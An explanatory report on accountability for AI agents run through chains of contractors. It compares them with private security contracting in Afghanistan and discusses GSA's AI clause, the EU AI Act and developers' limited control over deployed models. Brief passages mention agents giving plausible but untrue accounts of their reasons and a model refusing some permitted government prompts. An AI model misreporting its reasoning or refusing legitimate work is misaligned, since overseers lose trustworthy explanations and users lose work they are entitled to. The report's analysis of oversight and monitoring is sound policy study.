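# Keeping AI agents accountable when contractors and subcontractors run them

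## Who does what in a chain of AI contractors, and why private security is the comparison

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions such as sending messages or changing records, with little or no step-by-step human approval. Many of the companies and government bodies that use agents buy them as a service. The seller is often one of several firms linked by a chain of contracts. One firm may have trained the model, another may have given it tools and instructions, and a third may run it from day to day. If the agent does damage, each firm can blame another, and the people harmed may never have dealt with any of them.

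Governments have faced this problem before with human contractors. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States paid private companies to supply armed guards, and some of those companies hired subcontractors. When guards shot civilians, it was often unclear who was accountable. The rules, court cases and failures from those wars are a long precedent for work that a client delegates through layers of contracts.

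### Agents and the firms behind them

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set four tests. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It had to break a broad objective into steps, which in practice meant using outside tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It had to be able to change things on a computer, which excluded chatbots that only converse. Finally, it had to handle vague instructions across related tasks.

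*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the software has. This is the most useful distinction for anyone drafting a contract, because a client can write the goal into the contract but cannot list in advance everything the agent will do to reach it.

Four roles recur in these chains. The developer trains and supplies the model. The integrator builds it into a working agent with tools, instructions and data. The operator runs the agent from day to day. The client buys the service, and the agent acts on the client's behalf. "Prime contractor" and "subcontractor" describe a firm's place in the chain of contracts, whatever work it does. The prime contractor holds the contract with the client, and a subcontractor works for the prime contractor or for another subcontractor.

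One firm can fill several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the software around it and runs the agent on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. For HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate work with a company's customer records, the roles are divided among three parties. OpenAI provides the model, while HubSpot and the business customer share the integrator's job: HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer fills in templates and chooses which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product in which HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

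Militaries also buy AI through such chains. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for software that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. The software company Applied Intuition led one successful entry and plans to use OpenAI's model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions.

The names of the roles are not stable, and "operator" is the least stable. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, proposed a contract clause that defined four roles of its own. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the "LLM System Operator" was the firm that hosts the model on cloud infrastructure. That firm may have no role in supervising a finished agent. GSA then removed all four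 definitions from the final clause, effective October 19, 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a supplier now counts as a subcontractor if it provides goods or services in connection with the contract and handles government data.

European law uses yet another set of terms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The Act defines a deployer as the party that uses a system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues call that party the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, so a duty assigned to "the deployer" can fall on different companies in different documents.

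### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A US federal benefits agency hires a prime contractor to automate checks on payments. The prime contractor licenses a developer's model, builds an agent on it, and hires a subcontractor to run the agent. Over three days the agent wrongly stops 1,200 payments averaging $900 each, or $1.08 million in total.

| Party | Role | Has a contract with | What it is best placed to know or change |
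|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency | Client | Prime contractor | The benefit rules and the goal set for the agent |
| Prime contractor | Integrator | Agency, developer, subcontractor | The agent's instructions, tools and data |
| Developer | Developer | Prime contractor | The model's training and known weaknesses |
| Subcontractor | Operator | Prime contractor | The daily running of the agent |
| People owed the payments | None | None of the four | That the money did not arrive |

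The agency still owes the $1.08 million that was withheld, so that sum is not a measure of the damage. The damage is the rent that people could not pay in the meantime, the late fees, the hours on the telephone, and the agency's cost of correcting the mistake. The cause is also uncertain. The model may have misread a type of document, the prime contractor may have written a careless instruction, or the subcontractor may have ignored an alert on the first morning, and all three could easily have happened.

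### What accountability requires

A party is accountable when others can identify it, make it explain what happened, and make it bear consequences. A firm can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. The agency may know which firm ran the agent but get no usable explanation from it, or may get a full and candid explanation from a firm whose contract exempts it from paying anything.

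Identifying software agents is harder than it sounds. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that current agents lack verifiable identities and reliable authentication. It also finds that when one agent triggers another's actions, responsibility is spread among owners, users and designers and is hard to assign clearly.

Firms in the chain must answer to three groups, which want different things. The client wants the service repaired and its costs back. The state, as regulator and prosecutor, wants the law obeyed and wants to know about failures that might recur elsewhere. The people harmed want their money and perhaps compensation. In the invented case the client is part of the state, but the two still have different interests, because an agency embarrassed by 1,200 wrongful stops might well prefer a quiet correction to an investigation.

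Reed and colleagues take from earlier legal scholarship the idea that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it both knows about a risk and can control it. AI supply chains split this knowledge and control between parties. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how clients will use it. The firm that adapts the model works closest to where harm occurs but often has fewer technical resources than the developer. The user understands the task but may not know about weaknesses that others found further up the chain. Some risks arise only from how the parts interact, so nobody could have reported them beforehand.

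One proposal is to keep the user as the main responsible party and add duties for the other firms according to each one's contribution, knowledge and control. There is a good argument for this in some cases. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* points out that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably at the level of the model than through separate safeguards by every integrator. But somebody must first establish what each firm contributed, which is hard in a long chain of contracts.

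### Contracts, privity and indemnity

A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce. A subcontract is a separate contract in which a firm that has promised work to a client pays another firm to do part of it. If the subcontractor runs the agent badly, the prime contractor has still broken its own promise to the agency.

Privity is the rule that, in general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it against each other. Only three of the six possible pairs among the four organisations in the invented case have a contract. The agency has no contract with the developer or the subcontractor, so it cannot ordinarily sue either for breaking a promise made to the prime contractor. The rule can therefore leave a client with only one firm to turn to. The people who lost their payments have no contract with anyone, and their entitlement comes from benefits law. Courts make exceptions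 to privity, chiefly for outsiders whom a contract was meant to benefit, and a negligence claim does not depend on a contract.

Federal buyers know about this gap. GSA's first draft, in March 2026, made the prime contractor answer for any firm that directly or indirectly provided the AI system, even if that firm was not a subcontractor. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the June draft did not fully lift the burden of securing compliance from third-party AI providers. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, a term that a contractor must copy into its contracts with subcontractors. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that under GSA's final clause, the prime contractor remains responsible for implementation even after it copies the term.

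An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses from claims. Suppose the subcontractor has promised to cover whatever the prime contractor must pay because of careless running of an AI agent. The agency recovers its costs from the prime contractor, which then recovers them from the subcontractor, provided the subcontractor has the money and agrees that careless running was the cause. The indemnity does not establish what happened. It is also a private arrangement between the firms that sign it, so it does not by itself take away an outsider's right to sue the firm it protects. A firm confident that another will pay also has a little less reason to be careful.

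### Private security contractors

Private security contractors are companies that guard people, places or convoys, often with weapons and often abroad. The definition in Congress's defence legislation for 2008 covers guarding personnel, facilities or property, and any other activity for which contractors must be armed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's Use of Private Security Contractors* (2011) lists the armed work as guarding fixed sites, protecting convoys, escorting travellers and providing bodyguards for high-ranking individuals. Many of these companies also sell unarmed services, such as intelligence analysis and training, and some earn more than half their revenue from them.

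The Defense Department's use of private security contractors peaked at 15,279 people in Iraq in April to June 2009 and at 28,686 in Afghanistan in the same months of 2012, according to *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Peters, 2021). Both counts include unarmed staff and leave out guards who worked for the State Department or private clients. Guards were a minority of the department's contractors. In late 2009 it had about 218,000 contractor personnel of all kinds in the two countries, alongside 195,000 troops, according to *Department of Defense Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Schwartz, 2009). None of these numbers is exact. Congress's auditors called the department's quarterly reports a rough approximation, and officials attributed part of a 19% increase in armed guards during 2009 to better counting of subcontractors.

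The guards are a useful comparison mainly because the client was buying judgement. A guard on a convoy has seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a bomb, and no contract can settle the answer beforehand. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, between June 2009 and November 2010, a Defense Department security contractor in Afghanistan was 2.75 times as likely as a soldier to die in action. An agent reviewing a benefits file faces no such danger, but the agency, like the army, has delegated a decision to someone else's worker and learns afterwards how it went.

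The harm also fell on outsiders. A 2019 Pentagon manual, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Contractors*, warns that security services can affect relations with civilians more directly than any other contracted service. The best-known example is from September 2007, when Blackwater guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square (Carnegie Council, *Selling Security*, 2007). Detainees were also abused at Abu Ghraib prison, where contract interrogators worked beside soldiers, although interrogators are not security contractors in the statutory sense. Like the benefit claimants, neither the people in the square nor the prisoners had any contract with the companies.

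Private security contracting, like AI contracting, can involve several tiers of companies and cross borders. In March 2011, 95% of the department's security contractors in Afghanistan were Afghans, while in Iraq about 84% came from neither Iraq nor the United States. Both host governments required licences. Afghan rules capped a company at 500 employees unless the Cabinet agreed to more, and some companies working for NATO and the US government exceeded the cap or had no licence. A Senate committee found evidence that American money had passed through prime contractors to warlords. AI chains cross borders less visibly. The companies behind the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* include some incorporated in the United States, China, Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands, and their clients may be anywhere.

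Lawyers have begun to draw this comparison. In Opinio Juris' *AI Broke the Code* (2025), a scholar of the private security industry argues that lessons from its international standards and oversight bodies can carry over to other changing fields. The scholar also concedes that the association overseeing the guards' code of conduct cannot compel evidence or issue binding rulings, so some of those lessons are about what did not work.

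### Where the comparison fails

A criminal court trying a guard for a shooting considers what the guard believed and intended when firing. An AI agent has no intent that a court can try. Staufer and colleagues state that words such as "choose", when applied to agents, are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention. A court also cannot punish an agent, because it has no liberty or wages to lose. An operator can switch it off, but that is closer to a product recall than to a criminal sentence. The inquiry therefore has to turn to people and firms, and establish who configured the agent, who tested it and who saw the alert.

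Asking the agent for its reasons does not fill the gap. It will produce a plausible account, but Reed and colleagues stress that the account may have no connection to the truth. Guards can lie too, but a court can cross-examine them and punish perjury. Reed and colleagues also reject the analogy between agents and employees, partly because an agent built elsewhere may have a very different tolerance for risk from its user's, and the user cannot easily detect or correct the difference.

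A reckless guard does harm at one post at a time, but a faulty version of an agent can act in thousands of places at once. Competing products can share the fault, because almost all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Several clients might each look for a local error when the cause is a single change to a model that none of them controls. But one correction can repair every copy, whereas a security company has to retrain its guards one by one. Agents also tend to cause smaller losses to more people. A death can justify years of litigation by a family, but a stopped payment of $900 seldom justifies hiring a lawyer, even when 1,199 other people have the same complaint.

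AI agents ought to leave better records than private security contractors do. After a shooting, investigators have radio logs, cartridge cases and conflicting witness accounts. An agent's operator can keep what *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls decision journals, which record the inputs, the policy conditions that applied, the resulting actions, and every human approval or override. The journals can also include reasoning traces, but given the doubts about an agent's stated reasons, the log of its actions is much better evidence.

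Current practice falls well short of this. Of the 30 agents in the index, 10 gave detailed traces of their actions and 6 showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. A good record may also be held by the wrong party. Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. In the invented case, the subcontractor could have a complete log of all 1,200 stopped payments on its servers, but the agency would have no contractual right to read it unless the prime contractor had secured one.

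## Passing duties to subcontractors and knowing who they are

The agency in the invented case could have secured a right to the subcontractor's log, but only before it signed the contract. Suppose its contract requires the prime contractor to record every stopped payment and produce the record on request. Because of privity, that promise does not bind the subcontractor, whose servers hold the record, so the agency needs a flow-down clause requiring the prime contractor to put the same promise in the subcontract. A well-drafted clause also requires the subcontractor to include the promise in any subcontract of its own.

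The subcontractor still owes the copied promise to the prime contractor, which may not much want to enforce it. The prime contractor may need the same subcontractor for other jobs, or suspect that the log will show its own careless instruction. An agency that wants to act directly needs its own right, written into every subcontract, to read the records or order the agent switched off.

Copying the same deadline into each subcontract can also delay reports. If each firm has 72 hours to report a breach to whoever hired it, news from a subcontractor's subcontractor can take nine days to reach the agency, even when every firm reports on time.

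The arrangement can fail in three ways. The prime contractor may leave the clause out, either through oversight or because a supplier refuses it. A small integrator, for example, cannot change the terms on which a large developer sells access to its model. The prime contractor may also copy the clause into every subcontract but never check whether anyone obeys it. Or a subcontractor may hire another firm without telling the client, so the client doesn't know there is another firm to check. The US military had rules for every tier of its trucking contract in Afghanistan, but they still failed to reach the armed men working under it.

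### Host Nation Trucking

Under the Host Nation Trucking contract, private companies carried food, fuel, ammunition and armoured vehicles to American bases across Afghanistan. The fullest account is *Warlord, Inc* (2010), written by the majority staff of the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs after a six-month investigation. Six companies started work in May 2009 under a combined ceiling of $360 million. In July the Army raised the ceiling to $2.16 billion because the troop surge had increased demand so quickly. Two more companies joined in November, bringing the number of prime contractors to eight. Together they moved over 70% of the goods that reached troops in the field, in 6,000 to 8,000 truck missions a month.

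Under the contract, each company was "responsible for all security" and was to expect no military escort. Several of the eight owned no trucks, and at least one had no trucking experience. The companies hired Afghan trucking firms, which often arranged the guards, sometimes through another company. A convoy of 300 trucks from Kabul to Kandahar typically travelled with 400 to 500 armed men.

The largest supplier of guards was Commander Ruhullah, who had more than 600 fighters, escorted about 3,500 supply trucks a month and charged up to $1,500 for each. He worked under the licence of a registered company, Watan Risk Management, and seven of the eight prime contractors used Watan directly or through other firms. Several apparently did not know that Ruhullah was guarding their trucks, because their security subcontractors had used him without telling them. US Special Forces had once briefly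 detained him, but he had otherwise never met anyone from the Defense Department.

In 2008 Congress ordered the department to regulate armed contractors. The department's July 2009 instruction defined "contractor" to include subcontractors, so it formally covered Ruhullah. It required the department to account for contractors' equipment and to investigate shootings, deaths, injuries and alleged misconduct. A separate contract clause limited guards at every tier to weapons no more powerful than an AK-47, but Ruhullah's men carried heavy machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades. He told the congressional staff that he had never heard of the regulations and that they did not apply to him. If any firm had written the rules into its agreement with him, he seemed unaware of it.

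Almost everyone with a duty to check relied on somebody else's word. The contracting officers relied on the prime contractors and on the Army battalion that managed the trucks. The battalion relied on the prime contractors, who relied on the Afghan trucking firms. The prime contractors' managers had seldom seen a convoy on the road. Guards could not enter American bases, so they usually met the trucks many miles outside, where nobody managing the contract could see them. The officer responsible for technical oversight said his battalion had "zero visibility" into the subcontractors. In December 2009, two managers at one prime contractor each sent the military a list of the guards on its convoys. The lists were sent three weeks apart and only partly matched.

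The department had some warning, even though it did not know the details. In May 2009, within days of the start, one company's country manager sent officers a presentation in which he said that a warlord controlled access to a base and charged $150,000 a month. He wanted the Army either to deal with the warlord or to give written permission to pay him. Several companies raised the same problem at monthly meetings. Criminal investigators interviewed some of them in July, and those companies heard nothing more. In September an officer emailed all the companies under the subject line "Shake down money" to ask about payments for safe passage, and apparently none replied.

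The companies had reason to stay silent, because the battalion's commander had told them that if they were breaking the security terms, he would have to inform the contracting office, whose only power was to punish them. Flow-down clauses in general have this weakness. The prime contractor is often the client's only source of information about what happens further down the chain, and whatever it admits about its subcontractors is evidence that it has broken its own contract.

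The case against the department has limits. The House subcommittee's staff found no direct evidence that the money reached the Taliban, and several witnesses adamantly denied it. The department also refused to let the staff formally interview personnel deployed in Afghanistan. The contract did what the Army most wanted, because supplies reached almost every base and outpost and the convoys rarely needed help from American troops. The department therefore had little reason to look closely at how the supplies got there.

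The staff first recommended that the department contract with the guards directly rather than through trucking companies, which could not supervise small armies. The staff also wanted contracts that gave the department a clear view of every relevant subcontractor, and unannounced inspections on the road. Fogle (2010), in *Officials testify to Congress on convoys in Afghanistan*, reported that Army and Defense Department officials told the subcommittee what they were doing to keep contract money from the Taliban and other criminals. By then the military was setting up a task force, and General David Petraeus promised that it would examine even the subcontractors' subcontractors.

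### The Senate inquiry and the contractor register

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (October 2010) found the same pattern at fixed sites. At Shindand air base, the US Air Force hired a construction company, which hired the security firm ArmorGroup, which recruited guards through two local strongmen whom its staff nicknamed Mr. White and Mr. Pink. The two men had been enemies, and in December 2007 Mr. Pink killed Mr. White. The Air Force was indirectly paying both men, and three contracts separated it from the guards on its project.

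A client that does not know who works for it can try keeping a register. In 2008 the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development agreed to record their contractors in a shared database, the Synchronized Predeployment and Operational Tracker (SPOT). Companies had to enter their own workers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the three agencies disagreed about which workers belonged in the database, and that many local workers were missing. The GAO's *Private Security Contractors* (2021) found that the Defense Department still could not readily and accurately identify which contracts and people were providing armed security.

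Like the trucking contract, SPOT depended on subcontractors to disclose whom they hired. A prime contractor cannot enter a firm in the database if it has never heard of it, and a subcontractor that has quietly passed on the work has no reason to say so. A register of AI subcontractors would have the same problem, and it would be harder to check because inspectors could not count workers at a checkpoint when software does the work.

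### The GSA clause on large language models

American agencies now have a flow-down clause written for AI. The GSA clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, sets rules for protecting government data in large language models, which most agents run on. GSA announced the final text on September 28, 2026, according to the law firm Covington, and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

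GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its published regulation for a category of contracts. GSA tells its buying staff to follow a deviation instead of the corresponding regulation. The clause therefore has practical force now, but GSA can rescind it more easily than a regulation. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is to follow.

The clause applies when the government buys a product that has a language model as a material feature and that receives or produces government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, document tools and "agentic" systems among the products covered. The clause normally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use, such as drafting its own invoices with a chatbot. GSA's March draft was much broader and covered any AI that a contractor used in performing the contract, according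 to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

The prime contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. This applies at every level of the contract chain, because a firm that supplies another subcontractor also counts as a subcontractor.

The prime contractor must then show that it has done this. It must use "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors, keep a record of its checks, and obtain attestations, in which subcontractors state that they comply. It must notify the government's contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, which can include the usage policies that developers attach to their models.

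Attestations deserve some suspicion because the Army also had written statements about who was guarding its trucks in Afghanistan. They are useful mainly because a false one gives the prime contractor grounds to sue. The documented checks are more useful, provided that somebody tests the system instead of collecting signatures. "Best efforts" is a duty to try, and American courts differ on how hard a firm must try.

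Will's comparison of the June draft with the final text shows how GSA moved the boundary:

| Question | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms below the prime contractor must receive it? | Firms in four named roles: developer, operator, integrator, service provider | Firms doing AI work that also handle government data |
| How must the prime contractor check them? | Due diligence | Best efforts |
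| When can the government suspend the model? | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| What must the model's answers be like? | Free of "partisan or ideological judgments", under "unbiased AI principles" | Factual, as far as reasonable efforts can make them |

### The dispute over who should answer for a model

The June draft tried to bind the whole contracting chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it reached firms that might have no part in the prime contract. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that it drew more than 75 comments, with complaints from opposite ends of the chain.

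Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything that someone else's model does. It argued that GSA had no authority to make such a rule and asked the agency to withdraw it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, said that contractors can answer only for what they control. It said they cannot, for example, guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial developer's staff from reviewing content.

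Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may never see the data or learn that a contractor has used its model on government work, and it cannot sign a flow-down clause with a contractor it doesn't know about. Nvidia argued that the rule would therefore exclude open models from government contracts. The trade association PSC (2026) also called the flow-down duties unworkable for these developers and asked GSA to phase the clause in.

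These are good objections, and the trucking contract partly supports them. Making a company responsible for something it cannot see or control achieves little. But Palantir's argument goes too far. A platform provider cannot retrain a model, but it can test the model on the client's work, limit what the model can access, and refuse to offer one that fails. The House staff faced a similar mismatch between responsibility and control, and concluded that the government should contract directly with whoever had control. None of the company comments that Will quotes proposes that.

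GSA responded by applying the duties to companies that receive government data, as Nvidia had asked. A developer that publishes a model but never receives government data no longer counts as a subcontractor. GSA also exempted some open software from the terms on foreign ownership and control that prime contractors must pass down. The exemption covers "fully open" models, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the model, but not models whose makers publish only the weights. PSC got only a short phase-in, since the clause became mandatory three weeks after GSA announced it.

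*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the final text. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, was glad that the "unbiased AI principles", which she considered unworkable, had almost disappeared. An executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow those principles, and contractors must still supply related documentation on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the text was much improved, but warned that officials could still use the wording on accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. GSA replied that it had worked closely with those affected and reduced duplicate compliance work.

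### Would the wrongly stopped payments breach the clause?

GSA wrote the clause for the large shared contracts through which many agencies buy, so it protects the benefits agency only if the agency bought the agent through one of them. If it did, the clause covers the agent as an agentic system and the benefit files as government data. The prime contractor must comply and pass the clause to the subcontractor, which runs the agent and handles the files.

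Whether the developer has duties under the clause depends on where the model runs. If the agent sends each file to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the prime contractor must pass the clause to it. If the prime contractor runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, the developer never sees a file and has no duties under the clause. Assigning responsibility to whoever handles the data is sensible for leaks, but it has little to do with who caused a bad decision, because the model could misread the same documents in the same way in both cases.

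Nobody leaked data in the invented case. The agent's 1,200 stop orders are probably government data, because the June draft's definition included all content that the model generated in performing the contract, as Alston & Bird explains. But a duty to safeguard that data doesn't help someone whose rent is late because of a wrong decision.

The agency's best argument rests on the sentence about accuracy, which requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy when users ask for facts or analysis. Asking the model to check whether a claimant qualifies is arguably a request for analysis. The prime contractor would reply that GSA wrote the sentence about answers to questions, whereas this agent took an action, and that reasonable efforts sometimes fail. The strength of the agency's argument depends on which of the three possible causes was the real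 one.

| Possible cause | Most relevant term | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a type of document | Reasonable efforts on accuracy | No breach if the training and testing were reasonable |
| The prime contractor wrote a careless instruction | Reasonable efforts to configure the model | The agency's strongest claim |
| The subcontractor ignored an alert | No obvious term | The agency needs a separate promise about how the subcontractor runs the agent |

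The clause also gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that degrades a model's performance. If the developer had released a worse version on the first morning, the prime contractor could have met that deadline and still reported the change four days too late. The 72-hour notice would not help either unless there was a material violation of the clause, and an agent can stop 1,200 legitimate payments without one.

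The agency can suspend the agent at any time, but this helps only once it knows that something is wrong. The GSA clause sets minimum requirements for data protection and is not a general accountability clause, so the agency needs its own terms for the rest. It might require the prime contractor to correct wrongly stopped payments within a day, answer alerts within an hour, and copy both requirements into the subcontract.

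### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

European law relies less on firms to pass duties to their subcontractors by contract. The EU AI Act imposes duties directly on any firm that fits one of its definitions, whatever the firm's contracts say. Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

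Article 25 of the Act prevents a firm from escaping those duties by starting with somebody else's product. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

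The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A developer can therefore limit its obligations through its terms.

The article also covers suppliers that never become providers. A firm whose tools, services or components go into a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The article also protects trade secrets, which a reluctant supplier could cite as a reason to share less.

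If the invented case took place in Europe, the prime contractor would probably be the provider, because it built a benefits system on a general-purpose model. The agency would be the deployer. The developer would owe the prime contractor information under a written agreement. The subcontractor is harder to classify because it runs the agent every day on the agency's behalf, and the Act has no separate category for a firm that operates a system under someone else's authority. It might count as a supplier of services to the provider. In that case, its disclosure duties would again depend on a contract with the prime contractor, and the agency would not be a party to that contract.

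The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to firms that build on their models. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Until then, a European agency that wants this information from its suppliers has to negotiate for it, much as an American one does.

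### How far along the chain a firm can see

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of what a firm can see along its supply chain the "accountability horizon". Each firm can usually see its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps a step or two beyond them. It cannot easily assess risks that originate further away, or learn what happens there to the things it supplied. The horizon also moves, because firms change suppliers and online services change without their customers doing anything.

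The prime contractors in Afghanistan generally knew only the companies they had contracted with directly. An AI developer's knowledge may be just as limited. It knows that the prime contractor has an account, but it may not know that a subcontractor is using the account to decide benefit claims.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to trace these supply chains from public sources. They started with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ran Google searches on each for every month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract every relationship it found between two organisations, such as supplying a service, investing, or owning a subsidiary, from the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs. By October 2026 the collection held over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations.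 Anyone can search it, and each entry links to its source document, so readers can check whether the language model extracted the relationship correctly.

The links on the map do not form a simple chain. Some firms both supply and buy from the same company, and investment can be circular, with one company investing in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Cen and colleagues argue that these links should be mapped partly because responsibility is fragmented, and a regulator cannot choose where to intervene without knowing who is connected to whom.

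The map lacks the detail that an agency with a broken agent needs, though. It covers the large model providers most thoroughly, because the searches began with them, and it omits private deals. More than half of the organisations appear in only one or two entries. A subcontractor that runs an agent for a benefits office would be unlikely to appear, because few companies issue a press release about that sort of work. The map might show that the prime contractor buys from a particular developer, but not which firm was watching the alerts on the first morning. The agency would have to get that name from the prime contractor.

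## A developer's limits on use once others deploy the model

The model's developer often has no better view of the client than the client has of its subcontractors. It still tries to control how all of them use its model, usually through a usage policy that lists the purposes customers agree to avoid. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went to court against the Pentagon in a dispute over two items on such a list. The case put on public record how little a developer can do once its model runs on someone else's network.

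### How a usage policy is meant to work

The developer licenses the model on condition that the customer follows its policy, and it can end the licence or sue if the customer doesn't. To do either, the developer needs a contract with whoever is using the model, and it needs to find out about the breach. In the invented case, the developer's only contract is with the prime contractor. Even if the developer's policy requires a person to review every decision to stop a benefit, the subcontractor that runs the agent has never promised the developer that it will do this.

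The developer can therefore ask the prime contractor to impose the policy on its own customers and subcontractors. This is a flow-down clause that starts with the supplier instead of the client. It works only if the prime contractor is willing to enforce the policy against its paying customers and report them to the developer.

A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software that blocks them, so that the limits don't depend on anyone's promise. The developer has to predict which requests will be dangerous, and it will sometimes be wrong. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other firms to make the model usable there. Refusals also miss misuse that looks like ordinary work. For example, an instruction to stop a benefit payment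 looks much the same whether or not the claimant is entitled to the money.

Monitoring can catch some breaches of the developer's limits, because a pattern across thousands of requests may reveal a use that no single request does. To monitor use, the developer must be able to read the requests, or at least some data about them. If it finds a serious breach, it can suspend the customer's access, which takes effect at once when the model runs on servers the developer controls.

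When a customer runs the model on its own network, the developer loses most of these powers. The contractual promises still apply, but the developer can't see whether anyone is keeping them, and secrecy rules may stop the integrator from passing on what it sees. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the developer can no longer correct a bad one remotely. Monitoring helps the developer only if the customer shares the results. The developer can no longer suspend access to the model, though it can withhold the next version.

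Claude Gov, Anthropic's product for national security customers, has nearly all of these gaps. The table compares it with the commercial version, based mainly on undisputed evidence in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Full list of banned uses | Shorter list, agreed with the firms whose platforms carry the model |
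| Training | Anthropic can replace the model with a newer one | Anthropic can offer a new model, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Software scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene |
| Suspension | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model |

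Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called the usage policy for defence work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In this respect the company is more like an arms manufacturer than a private security contractor. A security company can order its own guards at the scene to stop, but Anthropic has no such control once it has handed over the model.

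### The dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 they have used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, which later objected to GSA's draft clause. For a time the Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

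By January 2026 the policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which software identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike itself.

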